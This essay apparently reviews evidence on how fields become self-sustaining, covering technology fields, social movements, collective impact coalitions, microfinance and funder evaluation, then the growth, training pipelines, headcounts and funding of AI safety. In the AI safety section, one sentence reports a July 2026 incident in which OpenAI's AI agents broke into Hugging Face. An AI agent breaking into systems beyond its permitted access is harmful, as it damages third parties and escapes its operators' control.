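Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied when a field that aims to develop a technology becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it can attract money and expertise without depending on a particular small group of people or funders. Both researchers come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They chose ten fields, including fusion power, quantum computing and RNA vaccines. For most of them, they recorded which of 29 factors were present in each year from 1920 to 2020. The factors included a prestigious advocate, an early prototype and funding that tolerates a high risk of failure.

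They judged that eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining. The median time this took, counted from the first deliberate work on the technology, was 18 years, though genetic circuits took 5 and clean meat (meat grown from cells) took 63. The more factors a field had, the more likely it was to be self-sustaining. Snodin tentatively suggests that a field with fewer than 13 factors is unlikely to become self-sustaining in the next year, while one with more than 20 may well do so. He takes this as a mild reason to doubt that any single intervention is the key to building a field.

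The two failures were atomically precise manufacturing, another name for Drexler's goal, and an effort to develop treatments for ageing. Both faced opposition from mainstream scientists, and neither had a prototype that did even part of what the full technology would do. All eight successful fields had a prototype and faced no such opposition in the year they became self-sustaining.

This seems to support both explanations for the failure of molecular nanotechnology, but the evidence is weak. If a factor is missing from two of the ten fields for reasons unrelated to success, the chance that those two fields are the two failures is 1 in 45. With 29 factors, one such match would not be very surprising. Two matches are harder to attribute to chance, but the way Snodin and Kinniment chose the fields could explain them. As Snodin acknowledges, they learned of both failures through communities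 drawn to ambitious ideas, which mainstream scientists are especially likely to reject.

The data have other weaknesses. Snodin and Kinniment usually spent only 10 to 20 hours on each field, mostly searching the web and reading Wikipedia. The same person recorded a field's factors and decided when it had become self-sustaining, so one judgement could easily have influenced the other. Some factors, such as having researchers available, are also almost part of what "self-sustaining" means.

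Their results conflict with one part of Frickel and Gross's theory, since most of the successful fields had no prestigious advocate when they became self-sustaining. But Frickel and Gross were mainly explaining how contested movements begin, and few of the eight successes were contested in that way. Most of them also did not need to be widely known, or easy to get people excited about, to become self-sustaining, which suggests that Drexler's fame could not substitute for experiments.

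Publicity seems to have helped when researchers had something to show. Clean meat received a lot of media attention around 2005, but Snodin and Kinniment thought the field could still have faded away five years later. They date its success to 2013, when the Dutch scientist Mark Post presented a burger grown from cells at a televised tasting. Private investment then grew substantially, though the first start-ups were already a couple of years old.

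A field can also recover after a long stall. Research on RNA vaccines lost support in the mid-1990s because the molecules caused deadly side effects in animals. Two scientists kept working on the problem for about a decade and found a way around it in 2005, which attracted commercial interest.

Neither bioethics nor cryonics was in the sample. Bioethics would clearly qualify as self-sustaining, because medical schools now pay for its courses and hospitals run its committees. Cryonics would probably fail for the same two reasons as atomically precise manufacturing.

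Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, the two failures in the study, stalled even though each had received more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, for at least a decade from funders willing to accept failure. A working prototype would probably help a field in this position more than further publicity or another conference. The National Research Council gave similar advice about Drexler's ideas in 2006, but it also noted that the tools needed to build his structures did not yet exist.

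## What the successful fields shared, and how strong the evidence is

Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics had devoted supporters and enough private money to survive for decades, but neither grew much. Besides persistence, field builders are usually advised to have an agreed measure of success, a coordinating body, funding that lasts for years, readiness to use outside events, and a group of people who stand to gain. The table compares these features across seven successful fields, including American environmentalism, which grew quickly without a central plan.

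| Field | Agreed measure | Coordinating body | Patient money | Outside events it used | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenage pregnancy | A one-third cut in ten years | The National Campaign | A small, steady budget; insecure federal grants | No clear example | Teenagers, who were not organised |
| Youth smoking | The smoking rate | Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, from 1996 | Nearly $700 million from one foundation | Leaked industry documents | Nonsmokers |
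| Same-sex marriage | States allowing it | Freedom to Marry | More than $153 million | Federal rulings it had not sought | Same-sex couples |
| Palliative care | Partly: hospitals with a team | Center to Advance Palliative Care | About $215 million | The failure of the SUPPORT study | Patients, and hospitals that cut costs |
| Conservative legal movement | None | None, though the Federalist Society connected people | Decades of foundation grants | Supreme Court vacancies | Businesses and conservatives |
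| Bioethics | None | None, though two institutes led | $10 million to $20 million | The Tuskegee scandal | Officials and judges who needed advice |
| Environmentalism | None | None | Mostly small donors | A vaguely worded law | Nearly everyone, but only slightly |

The last three fields succeeded without an agreed measure or a coordinating body. Their members wanted to change how judges, doctors or voters thought, which is hard to express as a target. Members of the other fields wanted results they could count, such as fewer pregnancies or more states with same-sex marriage. Whether a field has an agreed measure may therefore depend more on its goal than on how well its members are organised.

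Long-term funding was common among the successful fields, but it does not distinguish them from the ones that failed. A foundation funded geriatrics generously for years, and the number of geriatricians still fell. The potential to benefit many people is not enough either, since geriatrics could have helped millions of old people.

Six of the seven fields made good use of an outside event, so readiness for such events is the most common feature after money. It is also the easiest to find in hindsight, because any campaign that lasts for decades will have some lucky events, and historians write about the ones that successful campaigns used.

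Having an institution that can adopt the change and keep it going may matter more than any of these five features. Hospitals hired palliative care teams, legislatures raised cigarette taxes, and medical schools required ethics courses. But nobody was willing to raise geriatricians' pay, and cryonicists had no working procedure for hospitals to adopt. This pattern also comes from looking back at fields whose outcomes are known, so it is only a hypothesis until someone tests it on new fields.

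### Environmentalism without a central plan

In 1965, 17 percent of Americans told Gallup that air and water pollution was among the problems deserving more government attention. By 1970, 53 percent did, and pollution had risen from ninth to second on a list of ten problems. About 20 million people, a tenth of the population, took part in the first Earth Day that April, at about 12,000 locally organised events. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. These figures come from Muehlhauser, who read about environmentalism much less thoroughly than about bioethics.

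Foundations gave seed money to nearly every environmental group that started in the 1960s and early 1970s, and philanthropists helped pay for *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides. But large donors supported very few of the Earth Day events, and the biggest groups came to rely mainly on individual members. Muehlhauser concludes that the strategy of any small group is unlikely to explain the movement's success.

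The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, one of the environmental movement's greatest victories, was largely an accident. It requires federal agencies to assess how major projects will affect the environment. Senator Henry Jackson came up with the bill. The main environmental groups had almost no part in it and did not think it important when it passed. The clause on environmental impact statements was vague and was nearly left out of the final version. Environmentalists later noticed that they could sue an agency whose statement was missing or inadequate, and the first courts to hear such cases interpreted the law broadly. These lawsuits became one of the movement's main tools.

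The law was lucky for environmentalism, but organisations still had to bring lawsuits under it. About half of the 30 leading national groups in one study started between 1967 and 1973, so many were new when the opportunity arose. Foundations may have contributed most by helping to fund organisations that could use a law nobody had planned around. Environmentalism shows that a field can grow quickly without a coordinator, although its members might have achieved more with one. Americans could also see and smell the pollution, an advantage that many fields lack.

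### Who supplied the evidence

Bridgespan's account of what works comes mostly from case studies and interviews with people who led or funded the fields. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, its 2009 framework drew on more than 60 interviews with leaders in education, although it was meant for fields of every kind. Leaders and funders know what happened better than most outsiders do, but they have reason to believe their own work mattered. Researchers are also less likely to find the leaders of a field that collapsed.

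Some of the writers have a stake in their conclusions. In *Field Catalysts* (2023), Farnham and Quay urge foundations to support catalysts. Farnham helps lead Bridgespan's work on the subject, and Quay used to run their main example, the Student Experience Research Network. They disclose both facts, and the network may well deserve the praise, but an outsider's assessment would be stronger evidence.

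In GEO's *A New Role for Funders in Field Building Toward Social Change*, written for a network of grantmakers, Bridgespan's researchers said they had found "very few examples of true population-level change". They added that even the best-known successes, including the falls in teenage smoking and pregnancy, still had significant racial disparities.

A more basic problem is that the 2020 framework is partly circular. Farnham and colleagues define a field's phase by its impact, so fields in the last phase have more impact by definition.

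The framework's marks of maturity could be results of success, since research, members and money are easier to attract once a field is succeeding. In 1969 American environmentalists had two full-time lobbyists. By 1975 the 12 leading groups employed 40, but Congress had already passed many of the main environmental laws. Those laws had helped make lobbying worthwhile, yet someone studying the movement in 1975 could easily have concluded that the lobbyists had brought about the laws.

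### How long large changes take

In 2017 Susan Wolf Ditkoff and Abe Grindle of Bridgespan published a study in the *Harvard Business Review* of 15 large social changes, ranging from the end of apartheid to the spread of public libraries. Nearly 90 percent of the changes took more than 20 years, and the median was about 45 years.

Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Systems Change*, surveyed the leaders of about 100 field catalysts, and 87 percent believed they could reach their goals within two decades if they had enough money and support. Some may need less time than earlier efforts because they have narrower goals than ending apartheid or joined a field that was already well under way. But if the *Harvard Business Review* cases are any guide, most of these leaders are too optimistic. The 45-year median covers only efforts that succeeded, so it can't be used to estimate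 a new field's chance of success.

### Why studying successes cannot show what a catalyst adds

A list of successful fields cannot establish even a correlation between catalysts and success, although Hussein, Plummer and Breen described the link as one. Suppose a researcher finds ten successful fields and learns that eight had a catalyst. The invented figures below show three situations that would produce this result.

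| Fields | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a catalyst | 8 | 32 | 20 percent |
| Without a catalyst, situation A | 2 | 8 | 20 percent |
| Without a catalyst, situation B | 2 | 38 | 5 percent |
| Without a catalyst, situation C | 2 | 2 | 50 percent |

In situation A, catalysts make no difference, and most successful fields have one only because most fields do. In B, fields with a catalyst succeed four times as often as fields without one, and in C, less than half as often. The ten successes are identical in all three, so the researcher can tell the situations apart only by counting the failures.

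Nobody seems to have made such a count, but having a catalyst does not guarantee success. About half of the catalysts that answered Bridgespan's questions about impact reported promising progress, and only 10 percent said impact was accelerating very quickly at scale. Many of the others may need more time.

Even a complete count would not prove that catalysts cause success, because funders may prefer to create them in fields that already look promising. The economists who studied Henry Manne's course for judges largely avoided this problem by comparing judges who attended in different years. Such a comparison would be much harder to find for catalysts, because a country usually has only one field working on a given problem.

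### A study of 25 local coalitions

Cities and regions offer more cases to compare. Collective impact, which John Kania and Mark Kramer described in 2011, is a way for public agencies, charities and businesses to work together, usually in one area. They agree on a common agenda, track the same results, carry out activities that support each other and communicate regularly. A "backbone" organisation coordinates them, much as a catalyst does for a national field.

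*When Collective Impact Has an Impact* (Stachowiak, Akey and colleagues, 2018) studied 25 collective impact initiatives in the United States and Canada. Twenty of them could point to a measured improvement, such as higher graduation rates or fewer homeless veterans. This sample doesn't give a general success rate for collective impact, because the researchers chose from more than 200 submissions, some from the initiatives themselves, and took only those that had lasted more than three years. Some of the improvements also had other obvious causes. One initiative in Vermont, for example, reported an 11 percent rise in food jobs between 2009 and 2015, a period that began in a deep recession.

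The researchers visited eight of the initiatives and used process tracing to judge whether each had caused the improvements. For each one, they wrote out the supposed chain of causes, from better coordination to new services to a change in the population, and tested it against rival explanations, such as a federal regulation or a national trend. In three cases, they found strong evidence that the initiative had contributed and no plausible alternative explanation. In the other five, they called collective impact necessary but not sufficient.

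"Necessary" is too strong for some of these five. The researchers acknowledge that San Diego's campaign against childhood obesity used public health methods that might have produced similar results without collective impact. A coalition trying to reduce teenage drug and alcohol use in rural Massachusetts reported that state and national trends accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the decline.

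Milwaukee is one of the three stronger cases, but its initiative can explain only a small part of the decline in the city's birth rate among girls aged 15 to 17. That rate fell by 65 percent between 2006 and 2015, while the national rate for the same age group fell by more than half. The researchers credit the initiative with contributing to the part of the fall that went beyond the national trend.

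The choice of the eight initiatives is a bigger weakness. Stachowiak and colleagues picked initiatives that had followed the approach closely and had a documented improvement to explain. They had planned to visit two more that had followed it closely with less success. They decided that these had probably not had enough time, and visited two successful ones instead. The dropped cases could have shown whether an initiative can follow the approach closely and still fail. The researchers acknowledge that the study also had no comparison group and that most of its evidence came from insiders.

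The five initiatives without an improvement do not fill this gap. They had followed the approach less fully, scoring 2.1 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.6 for the eight that the researchers visited. In SSIR's *Does Collective Impact Really Make an Impact*, two of the researchers treat this as a sign that fuller implementation leads to greater impact. But the five were also younger, at five to eight years old, while the eight averaged 14. A young coalition is likely to be less organised and to have achieved less, even if neither causes the other.

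*Building Impact* (Riehl, Henig and colleagues, 2019) gives a more cautious assessment of eight collective impact initiatives in education. After more than 290 interviews and observations, the researchers called the initiatives a calming force that showed promise.

### Local success and a national rise in homelessness

Community Solutions, which ran the 100,000 Homes Campaign, now runs Built for Zero. The programme's member communities keep an up-to-date list of homeless people by name and try to make homelessness rare and brief, usually starting with veterans or people who have been homeless for a long time. By March 2023, 14 communities had managed this for at least one group, according to Farnham and colleagues' report on catalysts. Three of them had virtually ended both veteran and chronic homelessness.

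Meanwhile, homelessness rose nationally. More than 770,000 people were homeless on a single night in January 2024, 18 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD, 2024). The January 2025 figure was slightly lower, at 745,652, but still 27 percent higher than in 2013, according to CC News' *HUD Releases 2025 Annual Homelessness Assessment Report to Congress* (2026). Chronic homelessness, one of the problems Built for Zero concentrates on, was at its highest level on record, according to LeadingAge, which campaigns for older people.

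Ludden (2026) reports in *Homelessness in the U.S. saw its largest drop* that the total has since fallen to nearly 700,000, the largest drop in more than a decade. The Trump administration and advocacy groups disagree about why it fell. McKay (2026) suggests in *Who is homeless in America* that population changes and housing supply were partly responsible for the smaller fall in 2025.

The local gains may be real even though the national count rose, because fourteen communities are too few to change that count much and a coordinator cannot control rents. But these fourteen had the best results in the programme, so they do not show how much the typical member community gained.

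Veteran homelessness is the most encouraging exception. It kept falling in 2024, when homelessness increased in most other groups. *7 Takeaways from 2024 Point-in-Time Count Data on Homelessness* (Soucy and Hall, 2025) credits strong and coordinated investment in housing and services. Coordination may therefore work much better when somebody also pays for the homes, though the veterans' figures cannot show how much coordination and funding each contributed.

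### Microfinance: a large field with modest effects

Microfinance, which provides small loans and other financial services to poor people, grew far more successfully than most fields. Farnham and colleagues include it in their list of 36. Muhammad Yunus, a famous champion of the field, founded the Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and shared the 2006 Nobel Peace Prize with it. Microfinance also attracted governments, foundations and private investors, and by 2010 lenders reported more than 200 million clients worldwide.

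In six randomised trials in Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco, economists compared people or areas that were offered small loans with others that were not. In a 2015 overview, Abhijit Banerjee, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman concluded that the effects were modestly positive but not transformative. Some borrowers expanded their businesses, and loans gave people more freedom in how they earned and spent money. But the trials did not show that the loans lifted typical borrowers out of poverty, and many people who could have borrowed chose not to.

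Microfinance would have been considered a great success if measured by its number of lenders, clients and investors. Its growth was good evidence that people wanted the service, but not that it greatly reduced poverty. Field builders who measure their success by new organisations and funding could also mistake growth for progress on the problem they want to solve.

### How funders now measure progress

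Most funders cannot wait 45 years to find out whether their grants worked. In its July 2026 guidance, Bridgespan advises them to track changes in the field itself as intermediate results. Its main example is the Heising-Simons Foundation, which made 194 grants worth about $107 million between 2011 and 2023 to improve how young children learn mathematics. The grants supported a research network based at Stanford University, teacher training, new curricula, and play areas in laundromats where parents could count socks with their children.

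The foundation hired Kelefors Education Partners to evaluate the state of the early mathematics field, the foundation's contribution to it, and racial equity. In a survey of the foundation's education grantees, 79 percent of respondents said early mathematics was a higher priority in research than a decade before, and 59 percent said the same of public policy. Publications on the subject in leading early childhood journals rose from 50 in the five years before 2012 to 304 between 2018 and 2022. But the mathematics scores of American fourth graders stayed flat or fell, with a sharp drop after the COVID-19 pandemic.

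The rise in publications is probably real, and the foundation's research network is a plausible cause. But the network's own researchers counted the publications, and they would need to compare the rise with the growth of research on other early childhood subjects to show how unusual it was. The survey is weaker evidence because the people who judged whether their field was doing well had received the foundation's money. Test scores fell, so the foundation has not yet seen the national improvement it was aiming for, but this does not prove that the grants failed, since scores might have fallen further without them.

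Bridgespan argues that no single funder can take credit or blame for a national result, and that funders should ask whether they are helping to create the conditions for change. That standard is fair to a foundation whose budget is tiny compared with national spending on schools, but it makes failure hard to recognise. If the foundation would count a rise in test scores as success but take a fall to mean only that the field needs more time, it cannot use the scores to decide whether to spend another $100 million.

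Some of the guidance would reduce this problem. It advises funders to assess a field before they start, because people struggle to remember conditions from ten years earlier. It also suggests that advisers should agree on measures of population-level change and a timetable for them. Zoë Stemm-Calderon of the Raikes Foundation wants the measures to belong to the field, so that its members can use them to improve their work and not just to report to a funder.

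Evaluators can also look for harm. Another evaluation that Bridgespan examined covered Liberation Ventures, a catalyst and funder in the movement for reparations for Black Americans. The evaluators praised it for bringing in new donors but warned that it could become a gatekeeper and overshadow grassroots groups. Liberation Ventures published a letter explaining which of the evaluators' recommendations it would adopt and which it would defer.

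Funders could also test individual parts of a field more rigorously. Heising-Simons helped pay for Making Pre-K Count, a randomised trial of a mathematics curriculum in New York City preschools. If a fellowship or training course has more qualified applicants than places, its funder could choose among them by lottery, then compare the careers of those who got in with those who did not.

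## How the field of AI safety has been built

In 2017 a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI. By 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. It thinks public interest in AI caused some of this growth, but that the field would have grown much less without deliberate field building.

Most of that field building is what AI safety funders call capacity building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when Muehlhauser studied the growth of other fields for it.

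### From student groups to fellowships

Many people first get involved as students. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, for example, runs reading groups and retreats. Kairos, a nonprofit that started in 2024, gives such groups money and mentors. Its programme for them has grown from 15 student organisers a semester to more than 100, according to Kairos (2026). Other people begin with a course, such as those run by BlueDot Impact, which has a staff of seven and has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021.

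The next step is often a fellowship, in which newcomers work on a project with an experienced researcher. MATS, one of the best known, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS offered each fellow 12 weeks with a mentor, a research manager, housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. The mentors come from AI companies, government institutes and nonprofits. A round now has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to *Where do MATS alumni go*. Other fellowships prepare people for policy work or journalism.

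Shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London put people from different organisations in the same building. Conferences and workshops do the same for a few days at a time. Kairos planned six residential workshops of about 30 people each between June and November 2026. It considers short workshops the best way it knows to get people who already understand the subject to start working on it full-time.

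More people now want to enter the field than the programmes can take. SPAR, a research training programme that Kairos runs, received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. It expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos says that many of the additional applications were weak, but that the number of strong ones rose too. Some applicants said recent events had prompted them to apply, including a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

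According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation estimate that about 2,000 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and about 300 will complete other kinds. If so, the fellowships will train about twice as many people in one year as the whole field employed in 2025, although some people may complete more than one fellowship.

### How many people work in the field

The most detailed count of people working in AI safety is by Stephen McAleese. In 2022 he estimated that 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety research and 100 on other AI safety work, such as policy and advocacy. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), he put the figures at about 600 and 500. He used an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites to estimate how many of their staff worked on safety.

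More than half of the technical organisations on his list have five or fewer safety workers. The largest employers include AI companies and governments. He counts 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who together make up about one in eight of the field's workers.

The field's growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years works out to about 40 percent a year. But when McAleese fitted curves to his data, he got only 21 percent a year for technical workers and about 30 percent for the others.

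His curves start in 2010 and include a decade of slow growth, while the 40 percent covers only the three years after 2022. His method also makes the early field look too large. The published list gives one staff figure per organisation, and his yearly totals seem to use that figure for every year since the organisation began. They would therefore count 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it started.

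The 40 percent figure, by contrast, is likely too high, because McAleese probably undercounted safety workers in 2022. He estimated 400, but the organisations on the 2025 lists that already existed in 2022 have about 680. Some of those people joined after 2022, but he had probably also missed some organisations or defined the field more narrowly. The table compares his two estimates with the growth calculated from the 2025 lists for both years.

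| Workers and method | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, separate estimates | 300 | 600 | 26 percent |
| Other, separate estimates | 100 | 500 | 71 percent |
| All, separate estimates | 400 | 1,100 | 40 percent |
| Technical, 2025 list for both years | 386 | 604 | 16 percent |
| Other, 2025 list for both years | 294 | 489 | 18 percent |
| All, 2025 lists for both years | 680 | 1,093 | 17 percent |

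The second method misses hiring by organisations that already existed in 2022, so it probably understates growth. The true rate for those three years is likely between 17 and 40 percent.

McAleese's readers pointed out both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, said it had about 18 technical safety workers, not 10. He added that the lists left out many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without using the label. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on risks from advanced AI. McAleese agreed that he was counting people at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field.

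Nobody seems to have published a similar count for 2026. The closest is *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, in which the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson estimated how many people work on safety at just four companies. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her total as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI, where McAleese had counted 15 technical researchers and 10 people working on governance. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired that many safety staff in six months, so Olson probably used a much broader definition.

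80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took BlueDot Impact's courses now have full-time AI safety jobs. That would be about 90 percent of the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the field, so either the field is much larger than that or BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese would not.

### Coefficient Giving's survey of 329 people

Asya Bergal, who works on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, argues for such programmes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Bergal reasons that people can nearly double what they achieve by spending a little time persuading an equally talented friend to join the field for life. The argument depends on how easily people can be persuaded, and Bergal's main evidence on this is a survey.

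In 2023 her team asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers. Some worked at AI companies or at research and policy organisations, and others were promising people early in their careers. They could list any four influences, such as a partner or their own curiosity. Sixty percent listed at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. The most common influences were university groups (25 percent), 80,000 Hours (20 percent) and effective altruism conferences (12 percent). Only 2 percent listed MATS, which had begun in 2021.

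The survey is decent evidence that these programmes reached many of the people now in the field. But 60 percent is probably too high for the field as a whole, because the team found some of its respondents through the same kinds of organisations it was asking about. Respondents also knew that Coefficient Giving was running the survey, which may have made them think of the programmes it funds. Bergal acknowledges both problems and says her team tries to correct for some of these biases when it uses the results.

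The results are also old, mostly reflecting what influenced people between 2020 and 2022, when many entered AI safety through effective altruism. Bergal thinks people now more commonly encounter AI safety directly. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period, and someone who has used it needs less persuading that AI matters.

A person can also name a programme as a major influence even if they would have joined the field without it. People who attended the same programmes and chose other careers were mostly outside the sample, so the survey cannot be used to estimate how often a programme changes someone's plans.

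Bergal's interviews with individual researchers are more informative about this, though she chose people whose work she considers valuable. Neel Nanda, who does safety research at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance. He credits effective altruism groups, a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships with changing his mind. Marius Hobbhahn had planned to work on AI safety since his first week at university, when somebody gave him a book on the subject. A personal grant removed his financial worries, and MATS gave him the time and colleagues to start Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".

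### What placement figures leave out

MATS has trained 446 fellows, and says that about 80 percent of its alumni work in AI safety or security and about 10 percent have helped found new organisations. These rates don't show how much the fellowship changed people's careers, because MATS chooses people who are already able and interested, and many of them might have found such jobs anyway.

Other figures from MATS are less impressive, or at least harder to interpret. MATS reports that, of the fellows in its early 2024 programme who stayed for an extension of several months, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing and another 22 percent were doing some safety-related work. But a third of the group were working as independent researchers, which may mean living on short grants while looking for a job. In an earlier MATS survey, 10 percent of alumni thought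 the programme had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and 14 percent by one to six months.

Alumni who are doing well are more likely to answer surveys. MATS has hundreds of alumni, and a 2025 survey drew 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go* warns that these came mostly from engaged and successful people.

Kairos used a different method that does not depend on who responds. It had an AI agent search for the current jobs of everyone who had taken part in its programmes, and staff checked the results. They found about 80 people in full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. Kairos believes it was the main reason for a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the 80 had not taken part in any other AI safety programme. That is better evidence than a placement rate. However, Kairos does not say how many participants it searched for, and some of the 80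 might have joined another programme if Kairos had not existed.

80,000 Hours tries to allow for this in its estimate for BlueDot Impact. It assumes that the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 people now in the field about 10 percent more likely to join it, equivalent to creating nearly 100 careers. The arithmetic is reasonable, but the result depends on that assumption. If the true effect were 1 percent, BlueDot would have created the equivalent of about ten careers, which might still be good value for a staff of seven.

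A fellowship unwilling to choose among qualified applicants by lottery could instead compare the careers of those it narrowly accepted and those it narrowly rejected. The two groups would be similar in ability and interest, so a large gap between their careers would be good evidence that the fellowship made a difference. The larger programmes have thousands of applicants a year, which is more than enough for this comparison.

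### Many juniors and few people to supervise them

In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS to find out whom AI safety organisations need. Most interviewees worked on technical research. He found that many talented junior researchers were entering the field, but it had too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations that could not train people therefore hired only those who needed little supervision. These organisations relied heavily on recommendations from researchers they knew, because anyone can get a glowing academic reference.

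AI may be making this problem worse. Interviewees said senior engineers use AI coding tools far better than juniors, who often accept bad code. They expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people who could judge which research was worth doing.

For *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* in 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts. They found that large AI companies wanted experienced "iterators", people who can run many experiments on an existing research plan. By late 2025 organisations still wanted iterators, but most of the technical ones expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. MATS has not formally checked how accurate the 2024 predictions were.

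Other interviews mostly agree that experience is scarce. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that managers struggled to find people who could lead work on their own and who cared deeply about AI risk. In 2026, *New talent is coming to AI safety* drew on 25 more interviews, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to change careers. It found that people from other fields were now entering AI safety in response to calls for help.

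Kairos and 80,000 Hours are more worried about a shortage of generalists, who run programmes, manage projects and start organisations. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run the fellowship. Kairos trains generalists and 80,000 Hours needs to hire them, so both have an interest in this conclusion, but the difference in applications is striking.

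The two shortages can exist at the same time. The field has put much of its effort into training new researchers, and now lacks scientists to supervise them and managers to employ them. Training more junior researchers would therefore do little good until some of them gain experience.

Kairos disagrees with part of this. It once expected its most promising participants to take one to three years to start doing useful work, but now expects five to nine months, and is expanding its support for students. This estimate covers only the best participants, such as the top tenth in SPAR, so it is consistent with MATS's finding that organisations hire a few exceptional juniors and turn away many good ones.

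### What 17 experts thought the field had done wrong

The most detailed published interviews about the field's mistakes date from March 2023 to February 2024. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer funded by the research nonprofit FAR AI asked 17 experts what the first human-level AI would look like, whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and how the AI safety community might prevent one. The interviewer also asked which research would help most and what big mistakes the community had made.

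*What mistakes has the AI safety movement made* reports their answers to the last question. The table gives the main complaints and some of the disagreement.

| Complaint | Experts who raised it | A different view |
|---|---|---|
| Too much reliance on theoretical arguments about AI risk | 9 | Evan Hubinger said early researchers had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on |
| Too insular | 8 | Holly Elmore suspected that some people had wanted it that way |
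| Poor communication with the public | 6 | Some wanted less alarming language, but David Krueger wanted more |
| The existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind is probably bad | 5 | Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good by getting the public used to AI |
| Too little independent thought | 4 | None reported |
| Too close to the leading AI companies | 3 | Daniel Filan saw a need for pressure from both inside and outside |
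| Neglect of public opinion and government policy | 3 | None reported |

These numbers are minimums, because the experts raised the topics themselves and nobody asked the others whether they agreed. For example, three experts thought that campaigning for a pause in AI development was a mistake and one supported a pause, but the other 13 may have had strong views that they didn't mention.

The complaint about insularity is the most relevant to how the field recruits. Two experts wanted more contact with universities, because much AI safety research appeared only on the field's own websites and got less review than journal articles. Two others thought the field's jargon put newcomers off. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, worried that the field was too focused on gaining power by raising money, seeking influence in companies and governments, and recruiting even high school students. He thought this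 made outsiders distrust the field, and that the field should earn legitimacy by being open and competent.

The sample has obvious gaps. Five of the 17 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, although several experts criticised it. One reader objected that the list favoured people close to the AI companies and Open Philanthropy, who tend to be more optimistic. Another noticed that the complaints seemed to come from two camps that blamed each other. One wanted the field to be less theoretical and less extreme, and the other wanted it to be more independent of AI companies and more focused on policy.

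Some of the criticism is out of date. Experts were happier with the amount of experimental research by the time of the interviews, and most of the government institutes on McAleese's list started in 2023 or later. The worry about closeness to AI companies has become more pressing, because much of the field's funding may soon come from shares in those companies.

### Who pays for it

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving as a whole gave more than $1 billion that year (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), so capacity building received roughly 15 percent. The team had 11 staff, about a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers. It now concentrates on AI but also supports some work on other catastrophic risks. It has funded most of the programmes described above, including MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation and 80,000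 Hours.

Funding for Kairos has grown quickly. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records an earlier grant of $886,285. In 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Kairos $50 million for two years. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and 12 when it announced the grant, and aimed to have 18 by the end of the year. It planned to start an incubator for new organisations, a shared database of job candidates, and a team for short projects. Commenters on the announcement warned that Kairos might be growing too fast and trying too many things at once.

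Funders also help decide what the field does. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes "active grantmaking", in which a funder writes a plan for a new organisation and looks for someone to start it. Kairos thanked Coefficient Giving for pushing it to be ambitious and for substantially shaping its new strategy. Coefficient Giving's influence may well have improved the strategy, but when funders have this much influence, one funder's mistake can spread to many organisations.

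Other funders are smaller or give mainly to research. MATS also receives money from Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a grant programme, whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon, for research on making AI follow human intentions. It has announced its first 60 grants and £27 million in total funding. The AI industry's AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, also funds technical research.

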